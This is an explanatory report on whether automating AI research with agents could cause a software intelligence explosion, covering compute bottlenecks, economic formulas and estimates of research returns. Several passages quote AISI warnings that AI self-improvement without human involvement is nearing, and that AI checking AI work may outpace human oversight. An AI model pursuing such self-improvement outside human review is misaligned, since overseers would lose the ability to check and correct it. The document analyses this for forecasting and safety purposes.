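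A person still writes the request, so the 26% is weak evidence about whether AI can choose research questions. It does suggest that agents can now handle most of the steps between the request and the result in a large minority of tasks.

The rise is also probably steeper than the improvement in Claude's abilities. A task counts as AI-led only once Claude can do most of it, so if many tasks nearly met that standard in February, a modest improvement could make them all meet it within a few months. For the same reason, the rise could slow sharply if the remaining tasks are much harder.

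Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists for such measurements and that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky. An outsider can't tell whether the tasks that Claude leads are the important ones.

On 30 November, AISI published a letter from its leaders to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, which includes the 26% figure in its evidence, Inc. Russia reports. The letter also says that OpenAI's researchers each direct an average of almost six eight-hour days of agent work per day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. AISI thinks AI's role in building AI could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027. The letter says self-improvement without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months",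 as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

AISI's leaders are less certain in the letter than those lines suggest. They say they don't know when AI development will speed up or by how much, and they note that many of the figures are the developers' own estimates. They say shortages of computing power and new training data could slow progress, as could AI's inability to interpret ambiguous results by itself. Kirgis and colleagues saw this last weakness too. In a primer published the same day, AISI says AI systems now propose and test their own ideas in some projects, though people still decide which results to pursue.

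That division of labour may be hard to maintain. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. AISI warns in its letter that if agents write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to have other AI systems check the work, and any mistakes those systems miss could affect the next models. A company might therefore hand over interpretation to AI before AI is good at it.

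### Why judgement may lag behind coding

*Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a blog post by someone who does research with AI, gives the usual reasons for expecting a lasting gap between AI's coding and research abilities. The internet contains few examples of good decisions on open-ended problems, reinforcement learning has no reliable way to score such decisions, and people learn to make them through long immersion in a particular community.

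Examples are scarce partly because research is slow. In a year, an engineer may make hundreds of small code changes, most of which tests can check within minutes, while a researcher may decide which project to start only a handful of times.

Feedback is noisy as well as slow. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed with each other about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion raised agreement, which reached 68% among judgements made with strong confidence. An agent trained on the original scores would have learned mostly from noise. Baig and colleagues had to discard the great majority of the comparisons to get usable answers, which wastes a lot of experts' time.

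Unwritten knowledge is harder to measure, but the shadow evaluations hint at how much it matters. The agents had the official NeurIPS review form and could read any number of published papers, but they still didn't grasp what makes a result worth publishing. Research students usually learn this from supervisors who tell them that an experiment is too small or that nobody will care about the answer, and few of those conversations end up on the internet.

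### Why the gap may close

The blogger no longer believes the gap will last, and now expects AI to learn taste as well. One reason to agree is that judgement may improve simply as models become more capable. Jaffe and Sherburn found that since GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with every 15.7 points before. They suspect that companies haven't yet trained models directly for this skill, in which case deliberate training might improve it faster.

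TASTE, by contrast, found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than chance at picking the proposal researchers preferred, even though they were among the best models on general tests of agents. General ability seems to help a lot when agents quickly find out whether they were right, but there is much less evidence that it helps when they don't.

Records of past research could supply some of the missing examples. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* describes a model trained on 700,000 pairs of papers to tell which paper in each pair had more citations. It beat GPT-5.2 and other leading models at this, and a companion model learned to propose ideas that the first one rated highly. The main weakness is again that the method relies on citations, which measure popularity as well as quality.

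A company's own experiment logs are better training material because they contain results. The company can hide a result, ask the model to predict it, and grade the answer immediately, without running a new experiment. A model that predicts well can skip experiments whose outcome is obvious. Jaffe and Sherburn tested models on 1,173 recorded experiments. Guessing that each score would equal the previous one gave an average error of 0.61, and chance variation between runs made an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models had closed about half of the gap between those two errors. At the current pace, they would not close 90% of it until October 2030, though that projection doesn't estimate how fast they would improve if companies trained them on such records.

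Agents might also make up for poor judgement by trying more things. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* describes an Anthropic experiment on using a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers made modest progress in about a week. A group of agents, working for a combined 800 hours, came close to solving the problem completely. But people had chosen the problem, and a computer could score each attempt by testing the stronger model, so the agents didn't need to know beforehand which ideas were promising.

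Without such a score, someone has to pick out the good attempts. Kirgis and colleagues see some hope here, because their AI reviewers kept rejecting papers that deserved rejection. If AI can recognise good research before it can produce it, companies could use AI reviewers to choose among many attempts or to grade them in reinforcement learning. But the reviewers were tested on two bad papers, so one that rejected everything would have done just as well. A test of their judgement would have to include good papers too.

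Running many attempts also takes a lot of chip time. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and an expert's cost $9,123, nearly all of it for the expert's time. The company could buy 32 agent attempts for the price of one expert attempt, but those would need up to 1,280 hours of chip time instead of 40. That is a good trade if each experiment fits on a single chip, but a much worse one if it needs thousands.

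## Would experiments run short of computing power?

If AI did all the research on a fixed number of chips, a shortage of computing power for experiments would eventually limit progress. Researchers disagree about how fast progress would be by then. For a company with hundreds or thousands of times more research labour, published guesses range from about twice the normal pace to about 20 times. The first attempt to measure the effect produced opposite results depending on how it treated large experiments.

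### Why more researchers would still have to wait

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips for experiments, and testing an idea takes 1,000 chips for a week. The company can test 100 ideas a week. With a hundred times as many researchers, it would have far more ideas but still only enough chips to test 100 a week.

The extra researchers could make better use of those tests. If one test in 20 used to lead to an improvement, careful study beforehand might raise that to one in four, which would give 25 improvements a week instead of five. If they also found a way to test ideas on 100 chips instead of 1,000, they would get 250 a week. But the success rate can't go above 100%, and at some point the models tested are too small for researchers to learn anything about large ones, so going faster after that takes more chips.

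Sceptics add that the pace would then fall, because later improvements take more experiments to find than earlier ones did.

### How companies divide their chips

Experiments already use most of the computing power that AI companies devote to research and development. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on running its models for customers. The figures come from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last few months of the year.

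Epoch AI then estimated that the final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5 cost about $500 million. The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared them with OpenAI:

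| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These figures are shares of spending. Final runs account for a somewhat larger share of the actual computation, because experiments lose more chip time to crashes, debugging and waiting.

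Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Of that, $2.38 billion (27%) went to serving paying customers and at least $5.93 billion (66%) went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The rest went to free access for the public. Anthropic doesn't disclose how much of the $5.93 billion went to experiments.

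A company short of chips for experiments could reassign the ones it uses to serve customers or do final training runs, but the gains would be limited. If Anthropic had stopped serving all customers, its R&D compute would have grown by only about half, and it would have had no revenue. If OpenAI had cancelled every final training run in 2024, it would have had about 11% more compute for the rest of its R&D. To run several times more experiments, a company has to buy more chips or use its existing ones more efficiently.

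### A formula for the bottleneck

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a formula called the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function:

Y = (αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

For AI research, *Y* is the pace of software progress, *K* is the compute available for experiments and *L* is research labour, each scaled so that today's level is 1. The weight *α* sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and *ρ* sets how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1−ρ).

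When ρ is above 0 (σ above 1), labour can replace compute without limit. When ρ is 0, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, in which every doubling of labour raises output by the same proportion. When ρ is below 0, adding labour alone cannot raise output above a fixed ceiling.

Suppose α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, and labour rises from 1 to 100 while compute stays at 1. Then 100^−0.2 is about 0.40, and the average of 1 and 0.40 is 0.70. Raising 0.70 to the power 1/ρ, which is −5, gives about 6, so progress is about six times as fast. As labour grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero, the average falls to 0.5, and the speed-up approaches 0.5^−5, which is 32.

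| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Small changes in ρ change the ceiling a lot but barely affect the first column of speed-ups, so it would be hard to estimate the ceiling from the effect of a tenfold increase in labour.

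The ceiling also depends on compute's weight, α, which gets much less attention than ρ. With ρ at −0.2, the ceiling is about 6 if α is 0.7, 32 if α is 0.5 (equal weight for compute and labour), and about 410 if α is 0.3.

The sceptical argument takes ρ from other industries. One widely cited estimate for American manufacturing puts the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7, which makes ρ about −0.4 and the ceiling about 6. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies a ceiling between about 2 and 100.

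### One set of companies, two answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

The method relies on prices. Computing power became much cheaper over the decade, while researchers' pay rose. If computing power can easily substitute for researchers, companies should have responded by using far more of it per employee.

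By this measure, companies did substitute compute for labour. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, so when pay doubled relative to the price of compute, research compute per employee rose about sixfold. At that elasticity, adding labour can speed up progress without limit, even if compute stays fixed. If labour and compute have equal weights, a hundredfold increase in labour would make progress about 35 times as fast.

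The second version of the model replaces compute with the number of "frontier experiments" a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses to train its models. This assumes that experiments have to grow along with the models. A test at a thousandth of the size of the best model can be useful, but it has to stay at a thousandth as the best model grows. Better algorithms don't increase this number, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiment and the full-size model by the same factor.

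On this measure, the price trend reverses. Each unit of computation got cheaper, but models grew so quickly that the price of a frontier experiment rose faster than researchers' pay. The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more researchers are useless without more experiments, and vice versa.

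Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1, a software-only intelligence explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. They consider this fairly implausible, because a human staff of constant size could then cause an explosion too.

We can't tell from the data which version is right, mainly because companies don't publish their research compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated it from a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The second version defines the number of frontier experiments as research compute divided by training compute, so they had assumed that this number never changed. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

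The ratio also looks doubtful. Epoch AI later estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about nine times as much on the rest of R&D as on final training runs. Using the same wrong ratio throughout would not affect the first estimate, because the method compares proportional changes, but the estimate would be wrong if the true ratio changed over the decade.

The first version has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of the companies' training runs shouldn't have changed its estimate of the elasticity, which fell from 2.58 to −0.10. The estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. With a different method, Whitfill and Wu got 0.89, which is just below the threshold of 1 and implies a ceiling of about 300 with equal weights.

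### Is AI research like manufacturing?

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's analysis, thinks ρ for AI research probably lies between −0.2 and 0, higher than almost all the economic estimates. One of his objections is that sceptics extrapolate the formula too far. Economists usually estimate ρ from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, but automated research could change that ratio by a factor of thousands or millions. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range, which is a good reason to distrust both the sceptics' ceilings and, equally, the ceiling of 1,024 that comes with a ρ of −0.1.

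Davidson also finds the results absurd at the extreme. If ρ is −0.4, trillions of superintelligent researchers using today's chips would improve software only about six times as fast as today's human staff. He considers a maximum speed-up below 10 times implausible and doubts one below 30, because such researchers could shrink experiments, stop unpromising ones early, make every layer of the software more efficient and think of much better ideas. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment. Davidson concedes that a sceptic could accept the low maximum, and intuitions about trillions of superintelligent researchers are not very reliable.

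A more concrete objection is that the factory estimates count extra workers but not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much progress would speed up if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median answer was sixfold. That is slightly more than the formula allows even with unlimited labour at a ρ of −0.4, so either the researchers overestimate the effect of talent or the manufacturing figure doesn't fit their field.

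The bottleneck may also weaken over time. A factory that doubles its workforce overnight won't have enough machines for everyone, but over the years it can find methods that suit a larger workforce. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that this is why long-run growth fits a ρ of about 0. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. They might, but they would need to run experiments to try out the new methods.

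### Can small experiments replace large ones?

Davidson's next objection is that the supply of experiments isn't fixed. If better algorithms let a company train a model of a given ability with half the compute, it can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability with the same chips. *K* would then rise along with *L*, which would raise the ceiling.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the best models count (the frontier-experiments view). Davidson replies that over the past ten years the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell, yet algorithms kept improving at about the same rate.

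That is strong evidence against a rigid version of the sceptics' view, but larger scales may themselves have made new algorithms possible, as one commenter suggested under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a LessWrong post from 2025. Another commenter asked whether anyone could have developed reasoning models or tool use by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, which came out in 2019. Models that small may be too weak to show whether such a method works.

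*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* suggests that a company could get around this problem by settling on training runs of about 10^25 operations and doing many experiments near that size, instead of pursuing the largest possible model. It estimates that this would mean giving up a factor of about 1,000 in training compute, equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress.

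Jared Kaplan reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, which makes the sacrifice look smaller. A million H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed could do about 100 training runs of 10^25 operations every month, or 1,000 runs at a tenth of that size. Whether that is enough depends on how many ideas the researchers need to test, and a million AI researchers would have to share the 100 larger runs.

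Some improvements, such as better tools and instructions for an existing model, need little experimental compute. Davidson points out that the formula assumes the scarcest input limits all research progress, whereas a company with several ways to improve its AI needs only one of them to remain available. But some of these methods may give much smaller gains than a new training method.

### How much the ceiling matters

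Davidson estimates a 10% to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He counts it as an explosion only if effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. If better algorithms normally provide about a threefold gain each year, that much growth would ordinarily take more than ten years.

At a ρ of −0.2, the formula allows it only if labour grows to over 1,000 times today's level and ideas don't become harder to find. At −0.4, the formula rules it out.

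Davidson also argues that the exact value of ρ between −0.2 and 0 matters little in the early stages, when AI has multiplied research labour between tenfold and a thousandfold. The table supports this at tenfold. At a thousandfold, however, the speed-up ranges from 10 to 32 depending on ρ, a large difference for anyone trying to prepare.

### Three imaginary companies

*Slow corporations* approaches the question without a formula. It compares three companies that have the same total compute but very different amounts of research labour:

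| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All like the median at a frontier company | A typical mix | All like the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

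NormalCorp resembles a frontier company a few years from now. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after it has automated its research, with 200,000 AI researchers who each think 50 times as fast as a person. The reader has to ignore the practicalities of using 500 million chips for a week.

Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve far less than NormalCorp, because a week is barely enough time to plan an experiment, look at the result and plan another. The author guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's output in a tenth of its year or less. If taking away that much labour slows research at least tenfold, adding as much should speed it up by a similar factor. The author's best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

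This symmetry does not hold in the constant-elasticity formula. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.2, cutting labour to a hundredth makes progress about 17 times slower, while raising it a hundredfold makes progress only six times faster. The asymmetry arises because the formula treats today's mix of labour and compute as the balance point. Similarly, a wheat field with a hundredth of its usual water yields almost nothing, but a hundred times the water won't increase the harvest a hundredfold.

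AI companies may be near such a balance, since they choose how much to spend on staff and on chips. The author doubts this matters much. Research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, which makes it unlikely that labour and compute are in balance only within a narrow range. Companies have also never had the option of hiring staff who think 50 times as fast.

The post then describes hypothetical aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have just as many chips. To them, a human AI company would look like AutomatedCorp, and they could argue just as confidently that faster researchers would run out of compute. Anyone who thinks the limit lies just above human speed has to explain why it doesn't lie just above the aliens' speed.

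This moves the burden of proof onto the sceptics, but the figure of 20 depends on a guess about SlowCorp, and nobody has observed a company like it. A week may also be an especially bad length of time for people, who often need days to get started on a project. And a few brilliant people may produce most of the important ideas, in which case losing them would hurt much more than adding thousands more people would help. The argument allows for some of this by making the cut in staff from NormalCorp to SlowCorp much smaller than the increase from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp.

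### What AI researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to consider a similar scenario. In it, 30 AI copies replaced each employee and each copy thought 30 times as fast, for 900 times the labour in total, while compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate.

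The researchers' estimates put overall AI progress at between 2 and 20 times its normal pace, and they stressed how uncertain they were. That range hardly narrows the dispute. In the formula with equal weights, a twofold speed-up from 900 times the labour implies a ρ of about −1, and a 20-fold speed-up implies about −0.07. (The match is rough, because the researchers were estimating all AI progress and the formula covers only software.)

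Most of them said the main constraint was the time that experiments take to run. One said that experiments at their company were already queuing for chips, so more researchers wouldn't help enormously.

They disagreed about how much better the experiments could get. One thought that people are already good at choosing experiments and that noise in the results limits how good anyone can be. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, so AI researchers who found more of those could speed up research a lot. A third counted asking the wrong question as a bug and expected a large gain if every experiment avoided such mistakes.

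The gains would probably be larger for small experiments than for big ones. Most of the effort in a small experiment usually goes into writing the code, and companies remove most bugs during small experiments, before they start a large run. But one researcher warned that some methods work only at large scale. Training on human feedback, for example, works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2 at all.

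The sample was small and unrepresentative, with only five people, all from the interviewers' own professional networks. Forethought thinks their views best reflect those of researchers who expect fast progress. The interviews took place in March 2024, before reasoning models and capable coding agents, and none of the five had worked with anything close to an automated researcher.

### Chips for thinking and chips for testing

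The interviewers made the scenario easier in one respect by giving the company enough extra compute to run all its AI copies. A real company would have to find that compute, and the chips running AI researchers wouldn't be available for experiments.

*Slow corporations* assumes that the company sets aside a fifth of its 10 million H100s to run its AI researchers. That is enough for 200,000 of them at 50 times human speed. If only speed and numbers count, they supply 2,500 times the labour of the original 4,000 staff.

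With equal weights and a ρ of −0.2, 2,500 times the labour would make progress about 12 times as fast if the AI researchers needed no chips. If running them took a fifth of the chips otherwise used for experiments, progress would be about 10 times as fast. A fifth is close to the best share in this case, because labour is so plentiful that the company gains little from more of it and should keep most of its chips for experiments. If ρ were 0, the company should split its chips equally between the two uses.

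The amount of compute each AI researcher needs matters more. Current models often do their best work when they reason at length, which takes a lot of compute. If each AI researcher needed 100 times as many chips as the post assumes, the same fifth would provide only 25 times the original labour, and the speed-up would fall from 10 to about 3. The post acknowledges that the first automated researchers may be fewer and slower for this reason, but predicts that their compute needs will drop quickly. If they do, the company could add more AI researchers or return some chips to experiments.

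Outsiders can't see how companies make this trade-off now. Anthropic's filing puts its internal use of Claude in the same category as training and research. In September, Anthropic proposed that AI companies report how they allocate their compute. But the figure Soni reports from Anthropic's first disclosure covers only the share of research compute that went to safety work, about 6% in a sample week in July.

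Companies are also unlikely to keep the same number of chips while their researchers speed up. Tadepalli points out that faster researchers make each additional chip more valuable, which gives a company a strong reason to buy more. In his version of the formula, ρ is 0 and software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Ten times the labour then makes progress 3.5 times as fast. If compute also grows tenfold, progress is 10 times as fast. When Tadepalli counts the compute that Anthropic would have had reason to add, AI's share of the company's recent acceleration falls from METR's 80% to less than half.

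Spending on compute has risen steeply. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The company committed to about $50 billion of compute for all purposes in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. This growth may help explain why METR found no sign that a shortage of experiment compute would stop Anthropic's progress within a year.

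Increasing labour a hundredfold or more would strain the supply of computing power much more. A company can copy an AI researcher in minutes, but to get a hundred times as many chips it has to wait for factories and power lines to be built.

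## Do improvements get harder to find too quickly?

Researchers can't yet tell whether AI software would keep improving faster and faster on a fixed number of chips. Most estimates based on past progress suggest it would, by a small margin. But AI companies were also adding chips in those years, and allowing for that can reverse the answer. Training each new model also takes time, which would slow an explosion but probably not prevent one.

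### A growing workforce against harder discoveries

Forethought illustrates the race with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes three papers and the third takes 4.5, two researchers finish the second in 1.5 months and four researchers finish the third in just over a month. Progress speeds up even though each doubling takes more work than the last. But if the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18, those doublings take 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress slows down.

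The number *r* counts how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles once. For software to double once, total effort therefore has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Meanwhile, the previous doubling has given the company twice as many AI researchers. Dividing the extra work by the extra workers gives the change in time:

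Time for next doubling / time for last doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The two times are equal when *r* is 1, so the threshold is 1. The last column below assumes the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (a 1,024-fold improvement) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 54 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 months |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months |
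| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 3 months |

Progress can be fast even below the threshold. At an *r* of 0.7, software would improve about 32-fold in the first ten months. Forethought thinks AI capacity already grows at roughly that rate when new chips are included.

*r* also can't stay above 1 forever, because there is a limit to what software can get out of a fixed number of chips. Forethought sees no reason for that limit to be just above human ability, since humans are only the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science.

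### Estimates from past progress

If software and research effort both grow steadily, *r* is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. Forethought applies this to algorithms of all kinds. The typical algorithm for large problems became about 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7% a year. That gives an *r* of 4, though Forethought warns that this estimate rests on questionable assumptions.

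For image recognition, Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. It measured effort by the number of researchers in the field and estimated an *r* of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in fields further from today's AI run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists newer estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published with Epoch AI in 2025. They estimate 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09) and 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21).

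Ho and Whitfill don't trust these numbers much. They measured effort by counting published papers, which misses ideas from other fields. Language models, for example, depend on residual connections, a design feature that owes a lot to computer vision. If research outside AI companies grew more slowly than research inside them, counting it would raise *r*. They also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

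Forethought starts from similar data and makes two large adjustments. It first raises its best guess for *r* to between 1 and 4, because training efficiency leaves out better tools, better fine-tuning and entirely new abilities, and including them might multiply *r* by up to four. It then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers with a fixed stock of chips might find fewer improvements. Both adjustments are guesses, and together they affect the answer more than the data does.

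### The same history without new chips

Ho and Whitfill estimate how much a fixed stock of chips would matter. AI companies spend roughly two-thirds of their research money on compute and one-third on people. If companies spend sensibly, those shares reflect how much each input contributes, so Ho and Whitfill use them as exponents in a Cobb–Douglas function. Doubling the number of researchers without adding chips then multiplies total research input by 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, rather than by 2 as in the simple model.

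This divides the effective *r* by three. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and the top of its range falls to 1.07. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI's own staff and compute since 2022 imply an *r* of about 0.95, which falls to about 0.3. On these numbers, full automation would speed up progress at first, but the speedup would fade.

The calculation assumes that better algorithms never let the company run more experiments on the same chips. If doubling efficiency also doubled the number of useful experiments, both inputs would double and *r* would not need to be cut. The size of the cut therefore depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones, which is disputed.

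Ho and Whitfill think further analysis of old data won't settle this, and propose experiments. One would give researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and compare how many improvements they find. Another would check whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in larger ones. A third would measure how much past progress came from better data. However, testing a method at the scale of the best models costs as much as training one of them.

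Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest some cheaper options in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. A company could vary the amount of AI labour on a project instead of moving human staff around. It could also ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. That would cost almost nothing, but the managers would be guessing about a situation they have never seen.

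### Gains that appear only at larger scale

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve also differ widely. Most of the estimates in the table come from Cunningham and colleagues' review, and the sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho and others published in December 2025. The last column uses Cunningham and colleagues' assumption that research effort triples every year.

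| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining of frontier models (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining (Ho and others, 2024) | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of development (Whitfill and others, 2025) | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Progress inferred from benchmarks (Ho and others, 2025) | about 6-fold | 1.6 |
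| All stages of development (Ho, 2026) | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The choice of estimate is enough to put *r* above or below the threshold. The estimates differ partly because the higher ones include gains from beyond pretraining. The difference between the first two rows casts more doubt on a software-only explosion. It suggests that many new algorithms helped large models much more than small ones, so developers benefited from them only because they kept increasing training compute. Forethought had earlier raised the same worry, that each increase in scale may have brought a new set of easy discoveries and that a company with a fixed stock of chips would stop getting new ones.

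But Cunningham and colleagues also discuss another possible explanation for the pattern. Developers knew their next models would be larger, so they may have looked for methods that suit large models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for other methods.

One result suggests progress at a fixed scale can be quite fast. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year for a model that was small even by 2020 standards. Some of those methods may have come from work on larger models, though, so researchers might not have found them all without growing compute. Kaplan's account of Anthropic's 2026 models, most of which used fairly modest training runs, has the same weakness, because Anthropic's research compute was growing.

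### How much research does a better model add?

Most models of an intelligence explosion begin after AI has automated all research. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether today's partial automation is already enough for a *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that AI progress would speed up even with no growth in chips or human staff. This happens in their model if:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

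Cunningham and colleagues set the first term, *r*, to 1 because algorithms and research effort both grew about threefold a year. For the third term, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which a 2.7-fold gain in algorithms adds about 6.5 points. The middle term then has to exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point has to raise research effort by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

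The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI coding help was worth little. If that help had since made researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported in the spring, the gain would be about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required about a twelvefold gain over those 16 points.

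Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high. They also expect the gain per point to rise, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A doubling of research effort within 4.5 points would be enough.

The 15% threshold is uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year while research effort triples, *r* is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If that extra effort brings only ordinary progress, *r* is lower than Cunningham and colleagues assume. In a July note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid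 acceleration.

Progress could also speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute use by 90% reduces the total by 45%, and eliminating it reduces the total by only half. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. If the robot can reach only the lower branches, its contribution ends when those are bare, however fast it works. A better robot could reach higher, so whether progress stalls depends on how quickly the robot's reach improves.

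### More workers or more skilled workers?

Simple models count AI researchers as if enough weak ones could replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In such a model, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Radford, which seems wrong.

Tadepalli's own model separates two kinds of progress. *Efficiency* is how much research a chip can do on tasks that AI already performs, so raising it is like hiring more workers. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks eventually become the bottleneck, while if only capability improves, the same chips are spread across more tasks and the AI workforce never grows. Runaway growth requires an *r* above 1 for both.

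Tadepalli divides the growth in efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, by the growth in research staff, about 2.4-fold. On the model's logarithmic scale, the ratio is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

The figure for capability starts from METR's time horizons, which have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to compute. The lengths of METR's tasks suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Combining these figures with an estimate of how much unfinished tasks hold up the others gives a return of 3.45, well above the threshold.

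These inputs are all uncertain, so Tadepalli drew random values from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli says this is only a sign that the evidence points neither way, not the probability of an explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, but 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Measuring efficiency growth accurately would remove almost half the uncertainty.

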